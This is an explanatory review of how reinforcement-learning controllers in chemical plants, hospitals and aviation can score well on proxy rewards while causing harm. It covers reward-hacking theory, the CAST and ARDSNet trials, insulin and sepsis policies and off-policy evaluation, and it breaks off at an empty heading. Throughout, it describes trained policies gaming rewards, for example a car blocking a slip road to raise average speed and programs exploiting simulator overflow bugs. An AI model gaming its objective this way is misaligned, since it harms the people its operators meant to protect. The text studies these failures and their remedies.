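# Rewards that do not measure safety: reinforcement learning in industry, medicine and aviation, and how experts find the failures

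## Reinforcement learning in plants, hospitals and aircraft, and what its reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by maximising a numerical score. It suits problems in which each decision affects the situation in which the next is made, such as how far to open a valve, how much fluid to give a patient, or whether to tell a pilot to climb or descend. A chemical plant in Japan has used it to control two valves of a distillation column since 2022. Intensive-care researchers have mostly applied it to the records of past patients, and aviation engineers have used closely related mathematics to build a collision avoidance system.

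Someone has to choose the formula that scores a controller. The people responsible for a plant or a ward also want nobody to get hurt, but the formula may not include safety. If it does not, the controller can improve steadily on the only measure used to train it while the plant or the patient becomes less safe.

### States, actions and rewards

At each step the controller reads the state, meaning whatever the sensors or records show about the situation, and chooses an action. The system moves to a new state, and a formula called the reward function turns what happened into a number, the reward. The rule by which the controller chooses an action in each situation is its policy. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, write the total that training maximises, known as the return, as

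$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Weather, patients and pilots vary, so the same policy will not earn the same total twice. Training therefore aims at the expected return, the average over the possible courses of events.

A simple example is a thermostat trained by reinforcement learning in an electrically heated cabin in winter. Each hour, the thermostat reads the indoor and outdoor temperatures (the state) and switches the heater on or off (the action). The heater uses 2 kilowatt-hours in an hour. To lower the bill, the designer sets the reward at minus the energy used, which is −2 for an hour with the heater on and 0 for an hour with it off. A sensible policy that heats whenever the room drops below 18 °C might run the heater for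 ten hours a day and receive −20. A policy that never heats receives 0, the highest possible total. Training that works perfectly will therefore end in burst pipes, because the designer left the pipes out of the reward.

The designer could add a penalty, which is an amount subtracted from the reward for unwanted behaviour. Suppose the unheated cabin would spend fifteen hours of the day below 5 °C. A penalty of 1 for each of those hours brings the never-heat policy to −15, which is still higher than the −20 for heating. A penalty of 2 brings it to −30, so the trained policy turns the heater on. With any penalty, the trained policy will let the pipes freeze whenever the saving from not heating is larger than the total penalty. A constraint is a limit outside the reward, so no saving can make up for breaking it. The designer rules out every policy that lets the cabin fall below 5 °C and looks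 for the one with the highest reward among the rest.

Designers of real systems face the same choice. Luo and colleagues' controller for commercial cooling has almost the same reward as the thermostat, the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step, but comfort and equipment limits are constraints outside the reward. In medicine, Zhao (2026) argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a large negative reward is not enough to enforce an absolute clinical exclusion, because optimisation can still violate the exclusion if other rewards outweigh the penalty.

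### Trial, records and calculation

The best-known way to find a policy is trial and error. The program tries actions, observes the rewards, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher totals. Learning from scratch on a live distillation column would be reckless, so the trials usually take place in a simulator. For the Japanese controller, engineers first built a model of the plant and trained the algorithm on it, according to *"A world's first" is now routine*, an account by Yokogawa, the controller's supplier.

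A program can also learn from stored records of what the state was, what somebody did and what followed. Zhao notes that most reinforcement learning in healthcare works this way, because it is unacceptable to let a half-trained policy explore by trying actions on patients. But a program that learns from records cannot try an action to see what happens. It can learn only from the choices that clinicians or operators made, and the records may not include their reasons.

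Designers who already know how the system behaves need no trials at all. If they can write down $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a technique called dynamic programming computes the best policy from the equation

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of a state, the highest expected return available from that state onwards. For the thermostat, the computer would start with the last hour of the day, where the value is just the best single reward. It would use that value to find the best action for the hour before, and so on back to the morning. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains that dynamic programming and reinforcement learning solve the same equation. A learning program uses the transitions it has sampled instead of summing over all possible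 next states.

Collision avoidance is well suited to calculation because real collisions are so rare. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the present rate for jet transports at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, with a little over 75 million hours flown a year. A program that learned only from real collisions would get one example every eight or nine years. The designers of ACAS X, a newer collision avoidance system, computed its policy from a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold. This is strictly planning rather than learning, but the policy still maximises a reward, so leaving something out of the reward does the same damage.

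A system can also combine these routes. Luo and colleagues first trained their cooling controller on logged operating data, then retrained it daily as the log grew to also include the controller's own decisions.

### Three faults that look alike

The true objective is what the people responsible want, including the absence of physical harm. A sensor can seldom measure this every five minutes, so designers train the system on a proxy reward, a measurable score used in its place. An outcome-blind reward is a proxy reward that does not register the physical harm that matters. The phrase is a description, not an established technical term.

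A learned controller can do something alarming for several reasons. The reward may leave out the harm entirely or use a poor proxy for it. Or the reward may be fine, but the data or the model may misrepresent the effects of the controller's actions.

The thermostat's reward leaves out a harm, because none of its terms concerns the pipes. Zhao warns of the same fault in medicine, where a policy can exploit an omission and remain mathematically optimal. Omissions are easy to make because many things matter. For a single factory heating network, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, list operating cost, security of supply, energy efficiency, wear and carbon emissions. Several of these have no direct monetary price, so someone has to invent a weight for each of them or leave it out.

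With a poor stand-in, the designer did think of the outcome but chose a measurement that doesn't reliably track it. Zhao gives examples from hospitals. If length of stay is used to measure recovery, a policy can shorten it by sending patients home too early. Adherence to a treatment can rise whether or not the treatment helps. Death is much closer to what matters, but it is a sparse signal, which pushes designers back towards quicker and weaker ones. Zhao suggests testing the reward by varying its definition. If small changes produce very different policies, the researchers have found a problem with their specification and should not claim that one policy is best.

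Wrong predictions can lead to a bad policy even when the reward is right. Doctors treat the sickest patients differently from the rest, for reasons that hospital records capture only in part. A drug that doctors reserve for the sickest patients can therefore look harmful. A policy may also favour rare actions, for which the data provide the least evidence.

Rawat isolated this fault in a simulated market, a pricing problem with no physical danger, where the reward and the true value of six candidate policies were known exactly. Rawat then used a standard method to estimate each policy's value from 500 logged sequences of randomly chosen discounts. The resulting ranking was unrelated to the true one (a rank correlation of −0.04). The best policy spent three quarters of its time in market conditions that the log barely covered. When Rawat kept the same reward but used a log pooled from seven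 past policies, which did cover those conditions, the correlation rose to 0.70.

Lademann and colleagues describe a heating controller at the ETA Research Factory, a test site for industrial energy control. Its reward combined energy and maintenance costs with penalties for temperature deviations and frequent switching. The controller trained in a simulator whose energy totals over two days matched measurements to within 6 percent for electricity and 5 percent for gas. However, several of the simulator's fitted parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which hints at a problem in the model or the measurements. On the real network, the controller ran stably but performed well below its simulated results. A rule-based controller was set to take over if the storage temperature left its limits. The gap between simulated and real results showed lost performance rather than a hazard,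 and Lademann and colleagues present it as an open problem.

Comparing the predicted score with the real one is also a rough way to tell the faults apart. If the real score is lower than predicted, the prediction was wrong. If the score matches the prediction and harm still follows, the reward is more likely at fault, and the next step is to check whether any of its terms was meant to represent that harm. This method is limited because a controller can have several faults at once, and in medicine nobody learns the real score until somebody treats patients. It is still worth using because different faults need different repairs. Collecting more data does not help when a reward omits the pipes, nor does redesigning the reward reveal why a doctor withheld a drug. A reward is outcome-blind only if it omits a harm or uses a poor stand-in for it.

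### How far each sector has gone

Chemical production has gone furthest in using reinforcement learning. In March 2023 ENEOS Materials formally adopted a controller trained this way for its butadiene column at Yokkaichi. Yokogawa (2023) called this the first adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. Conventional controllers had not worked well on the column, and experienced staff had been setting the valves by hand. After nearly a year of testing, including a 35-day trial in early 2022, the companies reported that the new controller used 40 percent less steam than manual control.

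Yokogawa has since extended this general kind of automation to more of its business. In October 2025 the company announced that it and Aramco had commissioned several "autonomous control AI agents" at a major gas facility. AI functions became standard in CENTUM, its plant control system, with the version on sale since 19 November 2026, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

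The table shows the position in late 2026, with one example for each sector.

| Sector | Stage reached | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | In service | Two valves of the butadiene column at Yokkaichi |
| Cooling of large buildings | Live pilot | Luo and colleagues' tests at two sites |
| Factory heating | Live pilot at a research site; most studies only in simulation | The controller that Lademann and colleagues describe |
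| Health support by phone | Human trial | HeartSteps, which adapts prompts to be active |
| Intensive care | Mostly records only | The AI Clinician, a sepsis treatment policy learned from patient records |
| Airliners | Accepted as an international standard | ACAS X, computed by dynamic programming |

In medicine, reinforcement learning has been tested on people mostly for low-risk advice and seldom for treatment. The HeartSteps studies helped to establish the micro-randomised trial, which randomises each prompt rather than each person. Such trials give real evidence about people, but their reward is often a short-term behaviour, and Zhao treats the effect on lasting health as a separate question. The typical acute-care study in Zhao's review instead uses one or two intensive-care databases to estimate how a policy would have performed, a method called off-policy evaluation.

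ACAS X has international acceptance, but when Katz and colleagues wrote in 2025, regulators still required its predecessor, TCAS, on large aircraft. TCAS applies a set of if-then rules to straight-line projections of each aircraft's path.

### What counts as finding a danger in time

A check finds a danger before harm if it identifies a specific behaviour that could injure someone or damage equipment while that behaviour is still confined to records, a simulator or a supervised test with a working fallback. A disappointing score does not meet this definition, so the heating network's shortfall is not an example. An accident investigation comes too late to count. An intermediate case is when a safeguard blocks a dangerous action in a running plant with people nearby. The safeguard prevents harm, but people have already been exposed to the danger, so this is weaker evidence of a sound process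 than the same discovery in a simulator.

Published cases can show that any one of these checks is able to work, but not how often it does. If engineers describe a review that caught a dangerous setting, for example, readers would still need to know how many reviews let a similar setting through, and companies have little reason to publish those failures.

Rawat surveyed field use of reinforcement learning outside robotics, games and language models, found it rare and seldom well documented, and concluded that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulator runs or tests on historical data. Rawat's table of confirmed deployments contains no chemical plant, although ENEOS Materials had adopted its controller three years earlier. The evidence from Yokkaichi comes from the two companies with the most to gain from it. Their statement that "no problems were observed" has some value, since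 the column ran through winter and summer with outdoor temperatures changing by about 40 °C. But outsiders cannot learn from it whether the engineers discarded any dangerous policies in the simulator, or how many.

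## How a policy can score well and still do harm

Write $R$ for the true objective and $P$ for the proxy reward that replaces it in training. Each gives a policy $\pi$ an expected return, $J_R(\pi)$ or $J_P(\pi)$, but training compares policies only by $J_P$. A controller can therefore score well and do harm whenever some change of policy, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, has

$$J_P(\pi') > J_P(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi') < J_R(\pi)$$

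Switching the cabin thermostat from sensible heating to none can raise a policy's score while doing harm. Researchers call this reward hacking. It requires only a search for high scores and a reward formula that leaves out something important, not the cunning that the name suggests.

### Which proxies are safe to maximise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. A pair of reward functions is hackable on a given set of policies if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in strictly opposite order. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and no improvement in the proxy return within that set can lower the true return.

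Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no plan is worse for the owner than a plan with a lower score. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. In this house, a reward can safely omit rooms as long as their combined value is no greater than that of any single room it includes. A reward that omits physical harm will rarely pass that test, since one ruptured vessel outweighs many days of saved steam.

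Even the harmless version fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen. The reward for attic and bedroom ranks the first policy higher, 0.5 to 0, but the second is worth more to the owner, 1 to 0.5.

This happens in general because a policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for every combination of state and action, each multiplied by how often the policy reaches that combination. A policy can therefore be described as a list of visit frequencies, and a reward function defines a direction in which changing those frequencies raises the return. If two reward functions have even slightly different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Policies that can choose actions at random allow small changes in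 every direction. Skalse and colleagues proved that, on the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same return.

They also reported that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. The visit frequencies of two policies always do, and if the true objective prefers one of the two, a proxy that is not constant must either agree, which makes it equivalent, or disagree, which makes it hackable. The paper also extends the theory to policies trained in an inaccurate model of the world. It finds a similar impossibility result for them,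 but no counterpart to the guarantee for finite sets.

These theorems set a very strict standard, because a pair counts as hackable if any harmful improvement exists, even one that training might never find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative, and they leave open when a hackable proxy might be approximately safe, or safe under limited optimisation.

### Why a good proxy stops working

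Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in the behaviour they have seen so far. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this correlation. Over the states and actions produced by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, the proxy must have a correlation $r$ greater than zero with the true reward. This condition excludes absurd proxies that nobody would have chosen. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

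One example is a simulated motorway where a few automated cars travel among human drivers. The true objective is a short commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the policy with the best proxy score parks an automated car on the slip road and blocks everyone behind it. Motorway traffic no longer slows down to let cars merge, so the average speed rises, but the people stuck on the slip road never finish their commute. Human drivers almost never stop there for good, so the correlation under normal driving could not show what would happen if a car did.

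Laidlaw and colleagues proved a bound that makes this precise:

$$\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_{b})}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_P(\pi)-J_P(\pi_{b})}{\sigma_P}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the base policy, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_P$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under it. $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies differ from the base policy's, and is 0 if they are identical. The bound holds only if the base policy also enters every situation the new policy enters.

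Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy return by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the bound guarantees that the true return has risen by at least half a standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true return may have fallen. The proxy gain is the same in both cases, but the guarantee is weaker in the second because the policy has moved further from familiar behaviour.

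### Two medical trials with the same problem

Long before anyone trained a treatment policy, doctors found that treating a proxy could break its correlation with the outcome. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this. It enrolled patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress and randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. The proxy, the frequency of extra beats, had therefore already improved in these patients when the comparison began.

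After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3 percent) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), according to Journal Watch (1991). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the drugs raised the risk of death from abnormal heart rhythm, which they were supposed to prevent, to 3.6 times the placebo level (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9). The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, which were a sign of a damaged heart, but also caused lethal rhythms.

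The monitoring board found the excess deaths at an interim review in 1989, and the investigators stopped both drugs. Flecainide had been on the market since 1985, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for a more serious rhythm disorder, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. The drug now carries a boxed warning, the agency's strongest. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of deaths and cardiac arrests. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* cautions that doctors have since applied the CAST result to heart conditions that the trial did not study.

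A second trial, by the ARDS Network (ARDSNet), compared ventilator settings for acute respiratory distress syndrome, in which parts of the lung collapse or fill with fluid. Doctors used to compensate with large breaths of 10 to 15 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, according to the trial's report, *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000). Large breaths can also injure the lung by stretching it. The investigators randomly assigned 861 patients to breaths of 12 or 6 millilitres per kilogram. The patients on large breaths had better oxygen readings in the first few days, but 39.8 percent of them died, compared with 31.0 percent of those on small breaths, according to Arroliga, in *Acute respiratory distress syndrome*. A reward based on oxygen levels in the first three days would have favoured the large breaths. Researchers who design rewards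 for sepsis treatment face a similar choice between early readings and survival.

The ventilator result is less clear than the CAST one. *Is the Current Management of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Really Evidence* notes that the trial compared only two volumes and that the larger was somewhat above usual practice. The trial is therefore better evidence against 12 millilitres than for 6. *Lung-protective ventilation strategy in acute respiratory distress syndrome* reports that two of the five randomised trials comparing large and small breaths in that period found a survival benefit.

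In both trials, the investigators discovered the harm by comparing deaths between randomly assigned groups, but only after hundreds of patients had received the worse treatment.

### What happens as the optimiser gets stronger

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the problem systematically in simulation. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards across four tasks: directing automated cars, setting pandemic restrictions, playing an Atari game and dosing insulin. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, others measured a concept by the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes and scored the resulting policies on the true reward. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

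In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell abruptly, three times in the traffic task and once in the pandemic task. In the traffic task, small networks rewarded for average speed let the automated car merge, which slowed the motorway slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road. An engineer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen a healthy trend and no sign of the abrupt fall.

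Most of these proxies had a strong positive correlation with the true reward. The exception was average speed in the merging task, where Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation over whole simulated runs. Laidlaw and colleagues later found a positive correlation for the same proxy when they measured it moment by moment under human-like driving. The sign of a proxy's correlation with the true reward can therefore change with the behaviour or the unit of measurement.

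Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one. Random guessing would do this 50 percent of the time. One detector reached 88 percent on the pandemic task but 57 percent on one of the traffic tasks. Every detector in their main results scored below 60 percent on at least one task.

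None of the five failures was a physical injury. In the traffic task, journeys took longer and driving was rougher. The larger pandemic policies imposed restrictions early and kept intensive-care use low, but caused political damage that the proxy did not measure. The experiments are good evidence about how a proxy and an objective diverge, but they do not show how often the result is dangerous.

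In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the true objective, from the viewpoint of a patient who struggles to pay. Later papers swapped the two. In the original version, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. With insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. Performance on the true objective declined gradually, so this task was not one of the four with an abrupt change.

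### Saving money on insulin

Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator, which extends one approved by the US Food and Drug Administration for type 1 diabetes, but reversed the roles of health and cost. Health was the true objective, and the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. The base policy imitated a conventional glucose controller, and under it the two rewards were positively correlated, so the proxy met their definition. The table gives the median true return over five training runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero mean a healthier patient.

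| Policy | True return |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with actions kept close to the base policy's | −74.8 |
| Trained on the proxy, with visit frequencies kept close to the base policy's | −47.6 |
| Trained directly on health | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone made the health score about eight times worse than the base policy's. Keeping the actions close to the base policy's prevented this decline but brought no improvement. Blood sugar responds to the total of many doses, so a policy that gives slightly less insulin every five minutes looks almost normal at each step but still takes the patient far outside the healthy range. Keeping the visit frequencies close to the base policy's worked better because they include the glucose levels themselves. This method closed about 86 percent of the gap in health score between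 the base policy and a policy trained on health.

Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings so that reward hacking would occur when the policy was unconstrained. That is reasonable for testing a remedy, but it means these figures can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. They also report each remedy at the strength that worked best, judged by the true reward. A hospital that uses a proxy because it cannot measure the true reward could not choose the strength that way.

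### A reward that favoured an early end

A controller can also go wrong when its reward measures harm well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained insulin controllers on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The reward at each five-minute step was the negative of a medical risk score, which rises steeply when blood sugar is low. Because the reward was always negative and the simulation ended when glucose left the range of 10 to 1,000 mg/dL, a short episode with a terrible ending could score better than a long one with mediocre control.

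Fox and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, and a glucose level of 70 or 280 mg/dL has a risk score of 25. A half-trained policy that keeps the patient at either level indefinitely therefore scores −25/(1 − 0.99), or −2,500. A policy that drives glucose down fast enough to end the episode with a score of −1,000 would rank higher.

The controller needed a penalty for ending episodes early, at least when training started from scratch. Fox and colleagues foresaw the problem and subtracted 100,000 from the reward whenever glucose left the permitted range. On six simulated patients, this reduced catastrophic failures from 4.2 percent of test runs to 0.2 percent. A catastrophic failure meant glucose below 5 mg/dL, where recovery is highly unlikely. The figures overstate the danger because the simulated patients, unlike real ones, could not eat sugar when they felt unwell. When Fox and colleagues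 adapted an already stable controller to a new patient, they dropped the penalty and added 100 to every reward, which removed the advantage of stopping early.

### Why a penalty is not a limit

Like the thermostat's penalty, the 100,000 can be outweighed by gains elsewhere, and it counts for less when the harm is only possible. Suppose an action saves 10 units a day but has a 0.001 daily chance of causing a safety violation, which carries a penalty of 5,000. The expected penalty is 0.001 × 5,000 = 5 units a day, leaving a net gain of 5, so training favours the action. If the controller takes it every day for a year, the chance of at least one violation is $1-0.999^{365}$, or about 31 percent.

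The designer can raise the penalty, and above 10,000 the action no longer increases the expected reward. But if energy prices triple and the saving becomes 30 units, the action increases it again at any penalty below 30,000. The designer can instead limit the risk itself, and a limit of 0.0001 on the daily chance of violation forbids this action however much it would save.

Fox and colleagues found that a controller can have a low average risk and still fail catastrophically in some runs. They saved a version of each controller after every round of training and had to choose one. When they chose the version with the lowest average risk on validation runs, nearly a fifth of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure. When they first discarded every version that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL, then chose the one with the lowest average risk from the rest, the failure rate was 0.07 percent.

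Limits are also hard to specify and test. Laidlaw and colleagues note that constraints move the problem from specifying a reward to specifying the constraints. Someone also has to estimate the probability of a violation, and rare events are easy to miss. If the true chance of a violation is 0.001 per day, a 1,000-day test has a 37 percent chance of showing none. Fox and colleagues counted 20 catastrophic failures in one set of 9,000 ten-day runs. They would have counted none if they had stopped after the first five test seeds, which already amounted to more than 12 years of simulated data.

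Penalties and limits don't help if the program miscalculates the quantity they apply to. In 1998 the software researcher Robert Feldt described programs for an aircraft-arresting system, which catches a landing plane with a cable and brakes it. The score rewarded low forces on the plane. Some of the programs produced a force so large that the number overflowed the memory reserved for it. The simulator recorded the force as zero and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have killed the pilot. Feldt had evolved these programs by varying candidates and keeping the best scorers, so this was not reinforcement learning, but any search for high scores can exploit such an error. Some of Pan and colleagues' Atari policies likewise exploited a bug that held their plane still at the start of a level while the game ran on. In both cases the simulator needed fixing, not the reward.

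### Repairing a proxy with expert preferences

If the reward itself is wrong, the usual remedy is to train a policy, look at what it does, edit the formula and try again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automated the editing. Their method keeps the designer's proxy and adds a learned correction $g$:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

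The computer trains a policy on the current reward, then simulates courses of events under that policy and under a reference policy, which might be a simple rule or the controller already in use. An expert compares pairs of courses, one from each policy, and says which is better. The method assumes that the expert prefers course $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is $\tau_1$'s total reward minus $\tau_2$'s. If $d$ is 2, for example, the expert picks $\tau_1$ about 88 percent of the time. The computer then adjusts $g$ to fit the expert's answers, trains a new policy, and repeats the cycle.

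Many corrections would fit the expert's answers, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. Where the proxy already ranks two courses of action as the expert does, training keeps the correction $g$ close to zero. Where the rankings differ, training is set up to lower the reward for the worse course in preference to raising the reward for the better one. This suits proxies that reward bad behaviour too highly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard as the most common kind. They weaken this preference over time in case the proxy has some other fault.

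They tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks and on a small grid-world puzzle. In all four, the repaired reward produced a policy better than the reference policy, and it needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Even a random reference policy gave a useful contrast. The insulin result was the least secure, because performance eventually got worse when they trained on the repaired reward for longer than the repair process had. The traffic and pandemic policies held steady or improved under the same test. A repaired reward is still a proxy, and further training can exploit whatever the repair missed. Skalse and colleagues had similarly suggested that designers treat learned rewards in general as aids to learning a policy, not as specifications to maximise.

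A program generated the preferences in these tests from the true reward, with some random error, and no clinician took part. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that the final policy will be at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes unlimited data and error-free preferences based on how far each course of events falls short of the best possible one. They say it is unclear whether people would judge whole courses of events that way.

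A real expert would have to compare the records of two courses of treatment and give one overall verdict. In the insulin task, each course has 5,760 five-minute steps, or 20 days of glucose readings and doses. The harm must be visible in those records, and the expert must know how to weigh a brief dangerous low against weeks of slightly high readings. The hospital also needs a trustworthy simulator, because the method runs flawed policies to see what they do. Rare harms are the hardest to catch. If a policy injures a patient in one course out of a thousand, an expert who looks at fifty of its courses has a 95 percent chance of seeing no injury, in which case the expert's verdicts won't lead the computer to correct the reward for that harm.

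## Judging a treatment policy from past patient records

Researchers without a trustworthy patient simulator can still learn a treatment policy from hospital records. The best-known policy learned from such records is the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, a condition in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

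### How the AI Clinician learned

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used 17,083 admissions to five intensive-care units at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's data into four-hour steps, each with 48 variables such as vital signs, laboratory results and age. A clustering algorithm grouped steps with similar readings into 750 patient states. Each of the 25 possible actions paired one of five fluid dose levels with one of five vasopressor dose levels, and the lowest level of each was no dose.

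They then estimated the transition probabilities for dynamic programming by counting how often each action in each state led to each of the other states, ignoring transitions that occurred fewer than five times. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards.

The researchers computed 500 policies from 500 different clusterings, kept the one with the best lower confidence bound, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Those records showed only deaths in hospital, so the test used those deaths instead of deaths within 90 days. The policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid than the doctors had given, and vasopressors 30 percent of the time instead of 17 percent.

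This reward measures a patient outcome, death, directly. It gives a survivor with ruined kidneys the same score as one who recovers fully, but the AI Clinician's main faults are in its data and model.

Other sepsis systems also reward short-term readings. In *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Wang, Zhao and colleagues scored every two-hour step by the patient's lactate level and SOFA score, a measure of organ failure from 0 to 24. They then added 25 if the patient left intensive care alive, even if the patient died on an ordinary ward a week later, and subtracted 25 if the patient died in intensive care.

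The choice of reward changes the treatment a policy recommends. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, trained one policy on the final outcome alone and another that also earned reward whenever the patient's predicted risk of death fell. The second policy recommended an average of 419 millilitres of fluid per four hours, compared with 485 for the first.

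### Estimating a policy's value without using it

The main technique of off-policy evaluation, importance sampling, relies on cases in which clinicians happened to do what the new policy would have done. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic estimate as

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n,\qquad w_n=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

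Here $N$ is the number of patients, $R_n$ is the total reward for patient $n$, $\pi_e$ is the new policy being evaluated and $\pi_b$ is the clinicians' behaviour. The weight $w_n$ is large if patient $n$ received treatments that the new policy would often choose but clinicians seldom chose. If the new policy allows only one action in each situation, a single different choice by the clinicians makes the weight zero, and the record does not count toward the estimate.

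Suppose clinicians chose the policy's action 30 percent of the time at each of 10 independent steps. The chance that a record matches the policy at every step is $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million, so 20,000 records would contain about 0.12 full matches on average. Most likely there would be none, and the estimate would be zero. If there were one, its weight would be about 169,000, and if that patient survived, the estimate would be about 847 on a scale with a maximum of 100.

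Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, which keeps the estimate within the scale of possible scores. If the only matching record belongs to a survivor, the estimate is exactly 100, a perfect score based on one patient. Komorowski and colleagues used this version and also softened their policy, so that it took the recommended action 99 percent of the time and some other action 1 percent of the time. Every record then has some weight. But if the other 24 actions share that 1 percent equally, and clinicians chose each action equally often, a record that departs from the recommended actions once has about 1/2,400 of the weight of a record that matches them all.

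The number of records is therefore a poor guide to the quality of an estimate. A better guide is the effective sample size, often calculated as $(\sum w_n)^2/\sum w_n^2$, which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision. For policies that pick a single action in each state, Gottesman and colleagues counted the patients whose weight was not zero. They used the same Boston database and a similar design of 750 states and 25 actions. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 counted towards the learned policy's score, and their records averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

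A model-based estimate avoids the matching problem by simulating the policy with transition probabilities learned from the records. It varies less because it uses all the data, but every error in the model affects it. In Gottesman and colleagues' test, the policy's estimated score was about 70, while the doctors' actual results, with 21 percent mortality, scored about 30. With their discount factor, a score of 50 would mean that nobody died, so 70 would require every patient to survive and leave in about half the usual time.

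Doubly robust estimates combine the two methods. For a single decision, the formula is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\hat V(s_n)+w_n\big(R_n-\hat Q(s_n,a_n)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat V(s_n)$ is the model's prediction for the patient under the new policy and $\hat Q(s_n,a_n)$ is its prediction for the treatment the patient actually received. The weighted records correct the model's errors. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the clinicians' probabilities are right. With few matching records, much of the model's optimism remains. In Gottesman and colleagues' test, the learned policy seemed better than the doctors on a doubly robust estimate, but the advantage disappeared when they used weighted importance sampling without the model.

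### Why giving no drugs can look best

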